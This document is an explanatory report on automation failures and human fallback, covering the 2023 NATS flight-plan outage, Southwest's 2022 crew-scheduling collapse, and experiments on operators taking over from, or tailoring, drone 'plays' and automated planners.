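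Airlines describe a route as a list of waypoints, or named points on the map. Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates European air traffic, adds further waypoints and passes the plan to each country concerned. At NATS, a program called FPRSA-R picks out the part of the route inside UK airspace and sends it on for display to controllers. Controllers base their decisions on the program's output, although it recommends nothing and so is not strictly a decision aid. Like a route planner, it can fail outside its designed cases.

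The program found where the flight would enter UK airspace and began looking for where it would leave. It correctly rejected the first two candidates, because Eurocontrol had added them and they did not appear in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The program accepted it because the original plan contained a DVL, but that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass before crossing the Atlantic. The program's result therefore had the flight leaving UK airspace before entering it. The program treated the data as corrupt, raised an error and disconnected itself so that no false data would reach a controller.

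The airline's plan was valid. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint, but international naming standards normally prevent problems.

A backup system took over at once, received the same plan and shut down for the same reason. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but ran the same software. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly there to cover hardware faults. Software written separately might have kept running, but NATS told the panel that developing and checking a second program would be expensive. NATS uses different software only in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio.

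NATS's design document covered duplicate waypoints, but the programmers left that logic out. Testing did not catch the omission. NATS explains in its final report that not all the detailed steps in the document became formal requirements, and that testers checked the program's overall output on large volumes of historical and simulated flight plans. The panel thought the specified feature should have had its own test.

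The program had already processed more than 15 million plans, and a plan could stop it only if six conditions coincided. The failure was therefore rare, but it was not random, because the same plan caused it every time. The message containing the plan stayed at the front of a queue after the shutdown, so each time engineers reconnected the program, it received the plan again and shut down.

### Sixty plans an hour

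Staff at the Swanwick control centre could still type plans in by hand, but they normally did this only for the few plans that the software rejected, and they had seven terminals for it. The panel put the manual rate at about 60 plans an hour, which works out to about seven minutes per plan if all seven terminals were in use. The automated system handled 700 to 800 plans in a busy hour and about 900 at peak.

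The backlog after a given time is

(plans arriving per hour − plans entered by hand per hour) × hours

Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure. The table shows the backlog that would have built up if plans had kept arriving at a steady rate. The lowest rate, 400 plans an hour, is Tech Monitor's figure for usual traffic.

| Plans arriving per hour | Backlog after 2 hours | Backlog after 6 hours |
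|---|---|---|
| 400 | 680 | 2,040 |
| 700 | 1,280 | 3,840 |
| 800 | 1,480 | 4,440 |
| 900 | 1,680 | 5,040 |

At 60 plans an hour, staff would have needed 74 hours to clear all 4,440, even if no new ones had arrived. Halving the time per plan would still have left a backlog of about 4,100.

These figures describe the demand that NATS had to hold back, not a backlog of plans that staff had to process. The system that feeds controllers' screens stores plans for the next four hours, so controllers did not lose their data at 08:32. But the stored plans went out of date as flights changed speed, height or route, and staff had to spend much of their typing time on aircraft already in the air. NATS told the panel that it would need to restrict traffic after about two hours however much data it had stored, because by then staff could no longer enter the changes fast enough.

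Restrictions began at 11:00 with a limit of 360 flights an hour across the UK, which NATS estimated was roughly 75% of expected demand. The limit fell to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. If demand had stayed at 480 flights an hour, these limits would have held back up to 1,470 flights by 15:24, when NATS began to relax them. The actual number was probably lower, because the limits did not cover aircraft already flying or those departing from outside the European region.

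NATS's investigators found that staff were properly trained, qualified and rostered, though a company's findings about its own staff deserve some caution. The independent panel also found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure, which it called a significant achievement. The manual fallback kept aircraft safe but could not handle the traffic.

NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, on a round-the-clock roster for the seven busiest months, could manually achieve 80% of the automated rate at a cost of £10.75 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. On those figures, the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every seven to nine years, so cost alone is not a convincing reason to refuse to hire them. NATS's stronger objection was that manual entry on that scale would introduce more errors into the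 data that controllers use to keep aircraft apart. The panel accepted that a full manual replacement was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

Faster diagnosis would also have reduced the backlog. The engineer qualified to restart the whole system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. His restarts failed because the plan that had caused the failure was still in the queue. Engineers contacted the supplier only at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure, because the escalation procedure sent them through each level of in-house expertise first. By 12:58 they had isolated the message, and automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the call. If they had called at 09:30 and worked at the same pace, the system would have been running again at about 11:18, shortly after the first restrictions.

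### Another UK failure in 2026

A different fault reduced UK traffic again on 8 September 2026. NATS (2026) handled 6,094 flights that day, 24% fewer than the roughly 8,000 it had forecast. According to the preliminary report, as described in Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026), a higher-priority request triggered the fault by interrupting a request for an aircraft's identification code. The interruption stopped the update from finishing, which it would not have done a millisecond earlier or later.

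Controllers then had to hand flights over to one another manually, which reduced the number they could manage. The manual task differed from the one in 2023, but the result was similar. NATS reported that safety was not compromised, but thousands of passengers could not travel as planned. NATS expects to complete a full investigation within 60 days, and the regulator has six months for its own review, according to Airways Magazine's *UK Regulator to Review NATS Outage as Minister Says Resilience Falls Short*. Until both are finished, it is too early to judge why testing missed the defect or whether NATS could have handled more flights by hand.

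### Southwest's missing crew information

The UK system shut down and set off an alarm. Southwest Airlines' crew-scheduling software kept running in December 2022 but became less and less useful.

The US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) reports more than 16,900 cancelled or significantly delayed flights and over two million affected passengers. The department investigated refunds, call centres and flight notifications, and fined the airline $140 million. It did not establish why scheduling collapsed, and it closed a separate inquiry into unrealistic schedules without a finding. The explanation comes mainly from a Senate hearing, where the airline and its pilots' union had opposing interests.

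Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, gave the airline's account in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. Southwest had cancelled some flights before a winter storm, but conditions were worse than forecast. It had to cancel nearly all flights at Denver for about a day and a half, and at Chicago Midway for a similar period. A quarter of its flight crews were based at those two airports. Crews usually work a three-day sequence of flights, so a crew that cannot leave Denver on the first day leaves later flights elsewhere without pilots or attendants.

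As the storm moved east, the airline began cancelling flights shortly before departure instead of in planned batches. Schedulers could not record the changes fast enough, so the software no longer had accurate information about crews and could not work out who should fly next. It depended on people keeping its records up to date, which they had been able to do in ordinary storms.

A backlog of unrecorded crew changes can quickly make a solver useless. Suppose 100 changes arrive each hour and schedulers can record 70. After 10 hours, 300 are waiting, and a new change will wait more than four hours before it reaches the software. If the software then looks for a crew for a flight leaving in two hours, it will use outdated crew positions. Schedulers will have to correct its answer too, which adds to the queue.

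Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, described the collapse in written testimony. One program rearranged aircraft and passengers without properly accounting for crews, and a separate one assigned the crews, so the first could produce a recovery plan that the second could not staff. Crews spent hours on hold trying to tell schedulers where they were. Staff began tracking crews manually, which led to more calls and longer waits. By the union's figures, the airline operated 517 flights without passengers to reposition aircraft and crews, and between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers instead of flying. If these figures are right, the airline had many pilots available but could not match them to aircraft quickly enough.

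The union blamed years of underinvestment and pointed to a similar collapse in October 2021, after storms in Florida. It also noted that other airlines had used the same crew-assignment product through the December storm without trouble. Southwest's chief executive said the weather had overwhelmed the technology, which was not the cause. The two sides largely agree on how the failure happened and disagree mostly about who should have prevented it. The earlier collapse supports the union's view that managers had a warning, although the union chose that example while in dispute with management.

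On 26 December, Southwest cut its schedule by two-thirds for the next three days. In the invented example, a cut of that size would reduce new changes to about 33 an hour, so schedulers recording 70 an hour could clear the 300 waiting changes in about eight hours. NATS had also limited departures to reduce its workload. In both cases, people could catch up only once there was less work, and the reductions disrupted passengers' travel.

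Southwest has since spent $112.4 million on its operations centre, including software that helps aircraft and crews recover from disruption. The US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) gave the airline an $11 million credit towards its fine for the improvement that followed. Among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest ranked sixth for punctuality and eighth for completed flights in 2022, and third for both in the first nine months of 2025. Those rankings mostly reflect ordinary operations, so they do not show that the new software could cope with another mass cancellation.

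A change an airline knows about in advance can also push its schedule outside the conditions it was built for. Business Standard reports that IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled more than 4,200 flights between 1 and 9 December 2025, after the regulator fully applied stricter rules on pilots' rest. The News Minute's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore over December flight disruptions* reports that the regulator's committee blamed over-optimised schedules, thin crew reserves and deficient software support, among other failings. The full inquiry report is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed.

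### Experiments on taking over from automation

Laboratory studies usually measure how well one person takes over when automation fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments of this kind in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as the machine's role extends from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

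As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better in routine operation. Workload also tended to fall, though less clearly. But when the automation failed, performance was worse with more highly automated systems, and people were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely when automation selected actions rather than only analysing information. The icing experiment fits this pattern, since wrong commands did more harm than wrong reports of the aircraft's condition.

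In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Many laboratory experiments use simplified tasks and people with a few hours' training, whereas a professional crew has years of experience, colleagues to consult and several sources of information, any of which might compensate for what the automation takes away.

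Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test because it did not measure routine performance, used an unsuitable measure of awareness, and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off. These are serious objections to treating the result as proof that professionals are immune, but they do not show that an effect found in simpler tasks is equally large in a control room. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence for the direction of the risk than for its size in a particular workplace.

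*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2022) treats noticing the need to take over from automation and taking over as separate steps. Participants tracked and classified vessels in a simulated submarine task. One group worked without automation, another received recommendations, and a third had automation that classified the vessels itself. Late in the task, the automation began to classify vessels wrongly.

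People whose automation had acted for them did no worse than the unaided group once they returned to manual work. But they were less likely to notice the failure than people who had received recommendations, and they classified less accurately than the unaided group immediately after the failure. Testing only whether staff could do the job by hand would have missed this problem.

The distinction helps to explain the two aviation cases. NATS engineers received an alert immediately because the program was built to stop when it encountered an impossible route. Southwest received no equivalent alert because its software kept producing assignments as its information went out of date.

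### Skills that fade and skills that remain

Taking over also requires skills that people may rarely use. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

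Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This is only suggestive, because the study had just 16 pilots and did not assign anyone to be inattentive. Pilots who already found navigation difficult may have paid less attention to it. Still, the result is a reason to test planning and diagnosis separately from handling, since a pilot who can land smoothly by hand may have lost track of where the aircraft is.

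Recent practice may still matter for physical control. In *The Relationship between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots*, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) found that pilots' very recent flying experience was related to how they moved the controls. The two studies are compatible if a pilot's technique changes before the flight path becomes noticeably worse.

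Planning staff can also lack the training or practice to do by hand what a computer normally does. Staff at NATS's Prestwick centre had terminals for small corrections but were not trained to enter complete plans, so they could not take over work from the seven terminals at Swanwick. Airline schedulers who normally approve a computer's crew assignments may know every rule but have little practice at building hundreds of assignments from scratch.

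### What fallback requires

Fallback to manual control can fail at several points. Someone has to notice that the automated output has stopped or become unreliable. The people taking over need to know the current situation, including which information is out of date, and they need recent practice in the work the software normally does. They also need enough time to act and enough capacity for the workload. An operator who abandons a play that doesn't fit the situation and flies several drones by hand has the same needs.

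Strength in one area does not necessarily make up for weakness in another. Perfect detection did not help NATS staff type faster, and Southwest could make little use of its supply of pilots while schedulers could not tell where they were. Staff can also differ in how well they understand the fallback. NATS found that some staff expected the four hours of stored data to delay restrictions until it had almost run out, while those in the control operation knew they would have to act much sooner.

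Time and capacity can be checked before anything goes wrong. An operation can ride out a failure without cutting traffic if

time to detect the failure + time to repair it < time the reserve lasts

At NATS in 2023, the failure was detected almost immediately, but repair took nearly six hours and the reserve lasted about two. Once the reserve runs out, managers have to cut demand to the manual rate, and a smaller cut made earlier may prevent a larger one later. To know how much to cut, they need to have measured the manual rate at busy-day volume. A drill on a quiet morning, with a handful of plans and experienced staff, could go perfectly without revealing the backlog that would build up on a busy day.

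## Experiments with plays that do not fit the situation

Plays let one operator direct several drones with a few clicks. Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, gave operators three plays. One sent drones to circle a chosen place with their cameras on it, another sent them along a road, and the third prepared an attack on a vehicle. Without plays, an operator had to draw each drone's path on a map and steer each camera separately. To attack, the operator also had to ready the laser, switch it on, ready the missiles and fire. The attack play locked the cameras onto the target and readied the laser and missiles, so the operator only had to switch on the laser and fire.

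These plays were more flexible than recordings of fixed movements. The road play calculated new flight paths each time from the drones' current positions. But its designers had decided in advance that the task was to watch a road and that the drones would do this by flying along it. The play saves the operator time because those decisions have already been made.

Using plays could also change operators' habits and skills. An operator who calls the road play every day may lose practice at drawing paths by hand, or stop checking what the cameras show. Operators may also come to expect a play for every problem and spend time searching the menu for one. If a play has roughly the right name, they may call it without asking whether it suits the situation.

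### No play, or a poor one

Researchers who developed play-calling with US Army sponsorship use the term "non-optimal play environment" for situations where no play exists for what the operator needs, or the available plays fit poorly.

Suppose the operator has the three plays above, and a patrol loses radio contact behind a hill. A drone circling at the right height could relay the patrol's messages, but there is no play for that. The operator can see this from the menu and has to fly the drone by hand.

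Suppose the operator has to watch traffic on a road, but a flood has pushed the traffic onto a farm track half a mile away. The road play is available, and its name matches the task. The drones will fly along the flooded road and send back clear pictures of it. Nothing on the screen will show that the play has failed, so the operator has to work out that the empty road is suspicious.

A play can also stop fitting the situation after it starts. For example, drones may be watching the front entrance of a building when people begin to leave by the back. The play was a good choice when the operator called it, so checking the choice more carefully then would not have helped.

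Calling a poorly fitting play can be the better decision. In an invented example, an operator supervises three drones, and ten vehicles will cross each drone's area. If the first drone runs a poorly fitting play, it finds six vehicles, and the operator can check the pictures from the other two drones, which find eight each. If the operator flies the first drone by hand, it finds nine, but the other two get less attention and find only six each. The total is 22 vehicles with the play and 21 with manual control. An experimenter who counted every use of a poorly fitting play as overreliance would score the better decision as an error.

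### An unexpected event with three drones

Early experiments on plays mostly tested whether they help at all. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. They used plays, manual control (setting the points a robot should travel through) or both. The game is a reasonable setting for studying plays that do not fit the situation, because an opponent can spoil a plan that would otherwise have worked. However, the conclusion in the title is about overall performance, and a team can do well over a whole game while handling the few moments when a play fits badly poorly.

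In *Evaluating the Benefits and Potential Costs of Automation Delegation for Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2010), Shaw, Emfield and colleagues had operators supervise three simulated drones. They compared three levels of delegation, which differed in how much work an operator could hand over in one command, under two task loads. They also included an unexpected event that operators could handle only by taking manual control.

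Operators who had the highest-level plays and could also revert to manual control performed best and responded fastest to the event. If plays made operators passive, those with the highest-level plays should have been the slowest to take over.

This looks like the opposite of what Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found, which was that failures did more harm when the automation had been doing more of the work. But the automation in Shaw's study had not failed in the same sense. No play covered the event that came up, but any play already running on another drone could continue. The operator had also chosen what to delegate, so had some reason to know what each drone was doing.

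The result supports combining high-level plays with manual control. It does not show that high-level plays alone would be safe, since operators could not have handled the event without manual control. Each operator also provides little evidence about responses to surprise, because after one event that needs manual control, they may start watching for the next.

The same group later classified non-optimal play environments, and in 2011 it reported three experiments on some of them. Fern and colleagues cite this work and Shaw's among studies in which plays improved performance and reduced workload, compared with manual control or automation of one drone at a time. Again, an overall improvement is weaker evidence about plays that do not fit the situation than a score from only the moments when they did not fit. The studies also share several authors. Christopher Miller, who helped to develop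 the play-calling approach, worked on the 2005, 2010 and 2011 papers. This overlap is no reason to dismiss the results, but people with no stake in the interface need to replicate them.

### Two operators sharing a pool of drones

A later study by Fern and colleagues, published as a full NASA report with detailed scores, tested plays in a team. Two operators at linked control stations shared three or five drones. One operator watched an urban area and the other a suburban area. Only one operator could control a given drone at a time, but either could ask the other to hand one over.

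The 12 participants, in six pairs of friends or co-workers, were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week. None had flown an aircraft or a drone. Each trial lasted eight minutes and included 30 civilian vehicles to mark, six to eight military vehicles to track, and occasional chat messages to answer. In two to four cases, a gun appeared on the back of a military vehicle, and the operator was supposed to confirm the target with a second drone's camera and then attack.

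Everyone worked in three modes, and the order varied between pairs. One mode was fully manual, another added the three plays, and the third added tools for managing cameras, such as a display of where every camera was pointing.

| Average result | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
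| Time to attack in the urban area | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 seconds | 32 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

According to the abstract, plays gave better overall performance than either alternative. The evidence for this is strong in the comparison with the camera tools but not in the comparison with manual control, where the difference in overall scores was not significant. A 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 3 points worse with plays to 12 points better. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis allowed for differences between individuals but not for the dependence between partners, who shared drones and so could affect each other's scores.

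Plays had a clear advantage in marking civilian vehicles. Under the study's points system, this would account for about 3 of the 4.6 points between plays and manual control. Plays also halved the time to attack in the urban area, but the camera tools saved just as much time. Fern and colleagues think the time was saved by sharing information about where the cameras were pointing, which helped operators get a second camera onto the target among tall buildings and other traffic. If so, the prepared sequence of weapon steps was not the main reason for the speed. The overall score did not include time, so it did not reflect this benefit.

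The researchers did not design any events to fall outside the plays. Operators did not know when a gun would appear on a truck, but they knew it would happen and had a play for it. A play may sometimes have fit poorly by accident, for example if a building blocked the view of a drone assigned to the attack, but the researchers did not score such moments separately.

They nevertheless warn that the benefit was "directly linked to the suitability of the available plays", and that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit work whose tasks change often. In such work, they argue, it becomes critical that plays are easy to modify. This advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because all three plays suited the mission and nobody received a worse set for comparison. The results for tracking military vehicles slightly support the link, since none of the plays did the tracking itself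 and tracking accuracy did not differ significantly between the three modes.

The chat messages come closest to a task with no play. Operators answered a smaller share of them when they had plays than when they did not. Fern and colleagues describe this as a possible tunnelling effect, in which attention narrows to part of the work. Each trial had about six messages, so the drop was less than one message per trial. It was just as large with the camera tools, so any new feature on the screen might have caused it. Messages also had the lowest priority, so an operator who ignored one to watch a truck was following instructions.

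### Why the flight-planning result was different

Shaw's operators took over quickly from high-level automation, but four of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions in Layton and colleagues' experiment chose a poor route. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, and their designs give some grounds for choosing among these explanations.

Plays may leave operators with more attention to spare. Suppose hand-flying a drone takes 20 seconds of every minute, and supervising one under a play takes 5. Three hand-flown drones fill the whole minute. If an emergency on one of them then requires 40 seconds a minute, the total rises to 80 seconds, which is 20 more than the operator has. With plays running on the other two, the total is 50. If this explanation is right, the advantage of plays should grow as the task load rises. Comparing the results at Shaw's two task loads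 would test this, but the finding that one group did best overall does not show whether its advantage grew with the load.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Operators with plays marked more civilian vehicles, which suggests spare capacity, but their NASA scores did not show a lower workload. They also replied faster to the messages they answered, though this could be misleading if they skipped more messages when busy. Suppose replies take 20 seconds in quiet periods and 40 in busy ones. An operator who answers equal numbers in each averages 30 seconds, while one who ignores every message in the busy periods averages 20 without being any faster.

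Spare attention does not explain the pilots' choices either. A computed route also saved them work, and they had no other aircraft to look after, yet few of them questioned the forecast in Case 1. Extra attention helps when something on the screen needs a response, but it may not lead a person to question a plan that looks sound.

The misfit was probably more obvious in Shaw's experiment. Researchers can measure response time only for an event that starts at a definite moment, and an operator who has to take manual control has a problem that the running plays are plainly not solving. The danger in Case 3 had no definite start, because the route looked clear on the forecast map throughout.

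This difference fits both results well, and it limits the conclusions that can be drawn from Shaw's result. The lost patrol in the earlier example resembles the unexpected event, because the operator can tell that no play will help. The flooded road is closer to Case 3. An operator might respond to the lost patrol within seconds but keep watching the empty road for the rest of the mission.

Practice at the manual method is a less convincing explanation. Shaw's operators could revert to manual control, but the pilots could also sketch a route by hand, and several who chose the poor route had already worked out the better one.

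The drone results may not apply to operators whose manual skills have faded. The NASA participants completed at least an hour of practice scenarios before their scored trials, so their manual skills were fresh. An experiment that lasts a few hours cannot show how well someone would take over after calling plays every working day for a year. If drone operators lose skills in the same order as the airline pilots whom Casner, Geven and colleagues tested, they may still steer well after taking over but be slow to work out where each drone is and which one to move.

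The remaining difference is that the pilots had a tempting wrong answer, which they could return to when they found a fault in another route. A play starts from the operator's own idea of what needs doing, and Shaw's event required manual control, so no play offered a similarly tempting answer. The icing experiment also suggests that this difference matters, since pilots who received a wrong message did worse than pilots who received no message.

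The explanations that best fit the designs are the obvious misfit and the absence of a tempting answer. They are hard to separate because Case 3 differed from Shaw's experiment in both respects, with a misfit that was not obvious and an answer that was tempting. The experiments also differed in their participants, time pressure and measures. Shaw measured response times, whereas the flight-planning study assessed the quality of a plan.

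A poorly fitting play could recreate the pilots' problem, because the operator on the flooded road has a ready-made plan with a suitable name and would otherwise have to draw several flight paths by hand. Plays can also include recommendations. In the NASA study, operators could name the drones for a play or let the software choose from those they controlled. If the software always picked the nearest drone and a tall building blocked that drone's view, an operator who chose the right play and let the software choose the drone would be accepting a poor choice, possibly without looking at the others.

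## Tailoring plays and planners to the case at hand

An operator whose drones are following a flooded road could leave the play running or fly the drones by hand. With tailoring, the operator can also keep the play and change the part that doesn't fit, for instance by having the drones follow a farm track instead of the road. The play still saves most of the work it normally would, as long as the software allows the necessary change.

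### A task hierarchy that operator and machine share

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, modelled tailoring on how people delegate to one another. A supervisor can give an experienced assistant only the goal, or can also spell out some of the steps. Miller and Parasuraman argue that doing this with a machine requires the operator and the machine to share a hierarchy of tasks, so that the operator can give instructions at any level.

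*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes such a hierarchy for unmanned combat aircraft. The top task is "perform mission", which can be a patrol, an air attack or a ground attack. A ground attack must include flying in, attacking the target and flying out, and may include suppressing air defences. Flying in starts with take-off and ends with the flight to the objective. Each task is a template with blanks, such as the objective's location.

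The operator works down the hierarchy as far as time and interest allow, choosing between tasks and filling in blanks, and a planning program completes the rest. The program checks whether the plan is feasible with the fuel, aircraft and time available. It can grey out options that earlier choices have ruled out, and it reports the problem if it cannot complete a plan. In the prototype, an operator could get a workable plan for attacking an airfield with as few as five selections.

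A designer still has to decide how detailed the operator's instructions can be. Miller and colleagues distinguish the lowest level at which an operator can give instructions from the lowest level at which the software has to reason. For example, an operator might choose a destination but not a flap setting. Limiting instructions this way keeps the screen manageable, but also fixes in advance which details the operator can correct.

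The playbook prototypes offered fewer kinds of tailoring than the design allowed for. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller lists five things a supervisor might specify: a goal, a plan, something to avoid, something to include, and priorities for choosing between outcomes. The prototypes handled plans and things to include. Supervisors could not forbid something, such as flying through a particular valley, without additions to the software, and they could not yet create a new top-level play because nobody had built that function. Miller put priorities into a separate system, which allocated battlefield communications capacity according to a commander's stated values.

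### From a standard search to a tailored one

In an invented example, an operator has two drones to search for a missing hiker in a valley 2 kilometres by 2 kilometres. The standard search play sends the drones along parallel lines 200 metres apart, using daylight cameras. Its designers assumed open ground, good light, empty airspace and a person who stays put. But this valley is wooded, the light is fading, a rescue helicopter is working in the northern third, and the hiker is probably walking towards a footbridge. The rescuers on foot have also lost radio contact.

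| Change to the play | Kind of tailoring | Broken assumption it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Call the play as it stands | None |
| Fly the lines 80 metres apart | Set a parameter | The ground is open |
| Switch to infrared cameras | Set a parameter | The light is good |
| Stay out of the northern third | Forbid a step | The airspace is empty |
| Keep one drone circling over the footbridge | Add a step | The hiker stays put |
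| Alternate between searching and relaying radio messages | Compose a new play | Searching is the drones' only job |

These changes affect one another. With lines 200 metres apart, the drones have 20 kilometres to fly, and two of them at 50 kilometres an hour finish in 12 minutes. With lines 80 metres apart, they have 50 kilometres, which takes 30 minutes. If one drone circles the footbridge instead, the other needs an hour to do the search alone, but its battery lasts only 45 minutes. Staying out of the northern third cuts the hour to about 40 minutes, so the plan becomes feasible again.

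A feasibility check would catch the battery problem, because the planner models battery life. It would not reveal that trees hide the hiker from a widely spaced search or that the hiker is walking, so the operator has to supply those facts.

A play also relies on rules and priorities that people share without stating them, which Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls the "backplane". A football captain who calls a passing play doesn't need to tell the team not to shoot their opponents. Machines have only a few of these rules, such as returning to a set point when they lose the control signal. Miller expects mixing explicit instructions with background rules to produce surprises in any moderately complex system. In the hiker example, a drone that lost its signal might fly home through the northern third, because the operator changed the search play but not the rule for returning.

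### A base-defence station and an airline ground station

IMPACT, a US Air Force prototype, lets one operator direct air, ground and sea vehicles that defend a simulated military base. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022) describe a play that the operator can call to watch a building from the air. One program recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel, another computes a route around no-fly zones, and a third warns the operator if the vehicle will arrive late. The operator can accept the plan or add details that the software may lack, such as poor visibility, which affects the choice of sensor. For more control, the operator can build a play from scratch or steer a vehicle by hand.

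Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles. This conclusion covers the whole station, including its route planner, recommendations and displays, so it does not show how much tailoring contributed.

In the study by Frost and colleagues, 24 participants, half with a human teammate and half with an automated one, rated the station's display of the operator's tasks. They gave it 4.4 out of 5 for making clear which steps they needed to take. They also wanted a more obvious link between each task and the plays called for it, so the designers gave a task and its plays the same colour. A clear link could help an operator notice a misfit like the one on the flooded road, where the play is running normally but the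 task it serves, watching traffic, is not getting done. But the ratings don't show whether anyone noticed more misfits, and the team had not yet tested the new version.

NASA's ground station supported work closer to an airline dispatcher's. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017), participants monitored up to 30 simulated flights and diverted some because of bad weather, faults or sick passengers. A recommender program ranked possible airports by scoring them on factors such as risk, fuel, arrival time, distance and medical facilities. The operator could call any of 13 plays, each of which loaded a checklist and a preset weight for every factor.

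The medical-emergency play gave extra weight to arrival time and distance from a hospital. In one case, it ranked Cheyenne first because the airport was 3 nautical miles from a trauma centre. Denver's airport was closer to the aircraft but further from a trauma centre. An operator who thought the passenger needed to be on the ground sooner could use sliders to give arrival time more weight, then run the ranking again. This aid had the hospital information that the simpler rerouting aid lacked, but only because its designers had thought of medical emergencies.

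Four dispatchers and two pilots each worked one 50-minute scenario with the adjustable weights, electronic checklists and displayed reasons, and one without them. All six preferred having these features. On a nine-point scale, their average agreement that the weights improved the automation's handling of unusual situations was 7.8. They were also more confident in their chosen diversions with the features (7.8) than without them (6.3). But one said the program still "needs some TLC to be trusted", and they did not want it to make the decision for them.

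*Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, analyses the same sessions and reports what the participants did. Five of the six adjusted the weight on distance when a fire broke out in a lavatory. Two changed weights for bad weather at the destination, but only one did so for the medical emergency and one for a fire in the wheel well. When five out of six people correct the same setting, the preset is probably wrong, and a designer could use such records to improve the play for everyone.

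Participants reported less workload with the fuller version but took longer, at 101 seconds per change of flight plan against 64. An airliner at 450 knots flies almost five nautical miles in those extra 37 seconds. Moving the sliders accounts for only part of the added time, because participants also seemed to look at the recommendations for longer when they left the sliders alone. They may have spent the time on useful checking or on reading a fuller screen. Strybel and colleagues leave open whether it led to better diversions. The participants' confidence is not good evidence that it did, since confidence can rise whether or not the chosen airports are any better. The fuller version also differed in several ways at once, so even a clear improvement in decisions could not have been attributed to the weights.

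### Changing what counts as a good plan

Adjusting weights is a different kind of tailoring from adding or forbidding a step, because it changes how the planner judges every plan it considers. Planners of this kind give each plan a score, called an objective function. For two drones that can either explore or follow known targets, a simple one is

score = *a* × share of area searched + *t* × share of targets tracked

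where *a* and *t* are weights. Suppose plan A would search 60% of the area and track 20% of the targets, and plan B would search 20% and track 90%.

| Weight on searching (*a*) | Weight on tracking (*t*) | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.245 | A |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.91 | B |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.10 | B |

The drones and targets are the same in each row. If the commander's priorities change from exploring to tracking but the weights stay fixed, the planner will keep choosing plan A without making any arithmetic error.

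Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested whether letting operators change such weights during a mission would help. Thirty people, mostly students, each directed four simulated vehicles that searched for ten hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed. Ten participants had a planner with a fixed objective. Another ten could select one of five priorities at a time: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search requests, tracking, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The last ten could select any combination.

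Selected priorities had a weight of 1.0 and unselected ones had 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected so that the planner would never schedule an attack without permission. The researchers let users only turn each priority on or off, to keep them from anchoring on a starting value. This was a risk with the NASA sliders, which began at preset weights.

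Each participant flew two 20-minute missions. The orders stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other. A new order might be to search widely and destroy nothing, or to track all targets closely. If fixed weights make a planner brittle when priorities change, the brittleness should have shown up in the mission with changing orders.

Overall, the three groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, tracking time or hostile targets destroyed. But each group had only ten people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The group with the fixed objective could also still influence the plan by creating search tasks or asking the planner to fit in a task it had left out.

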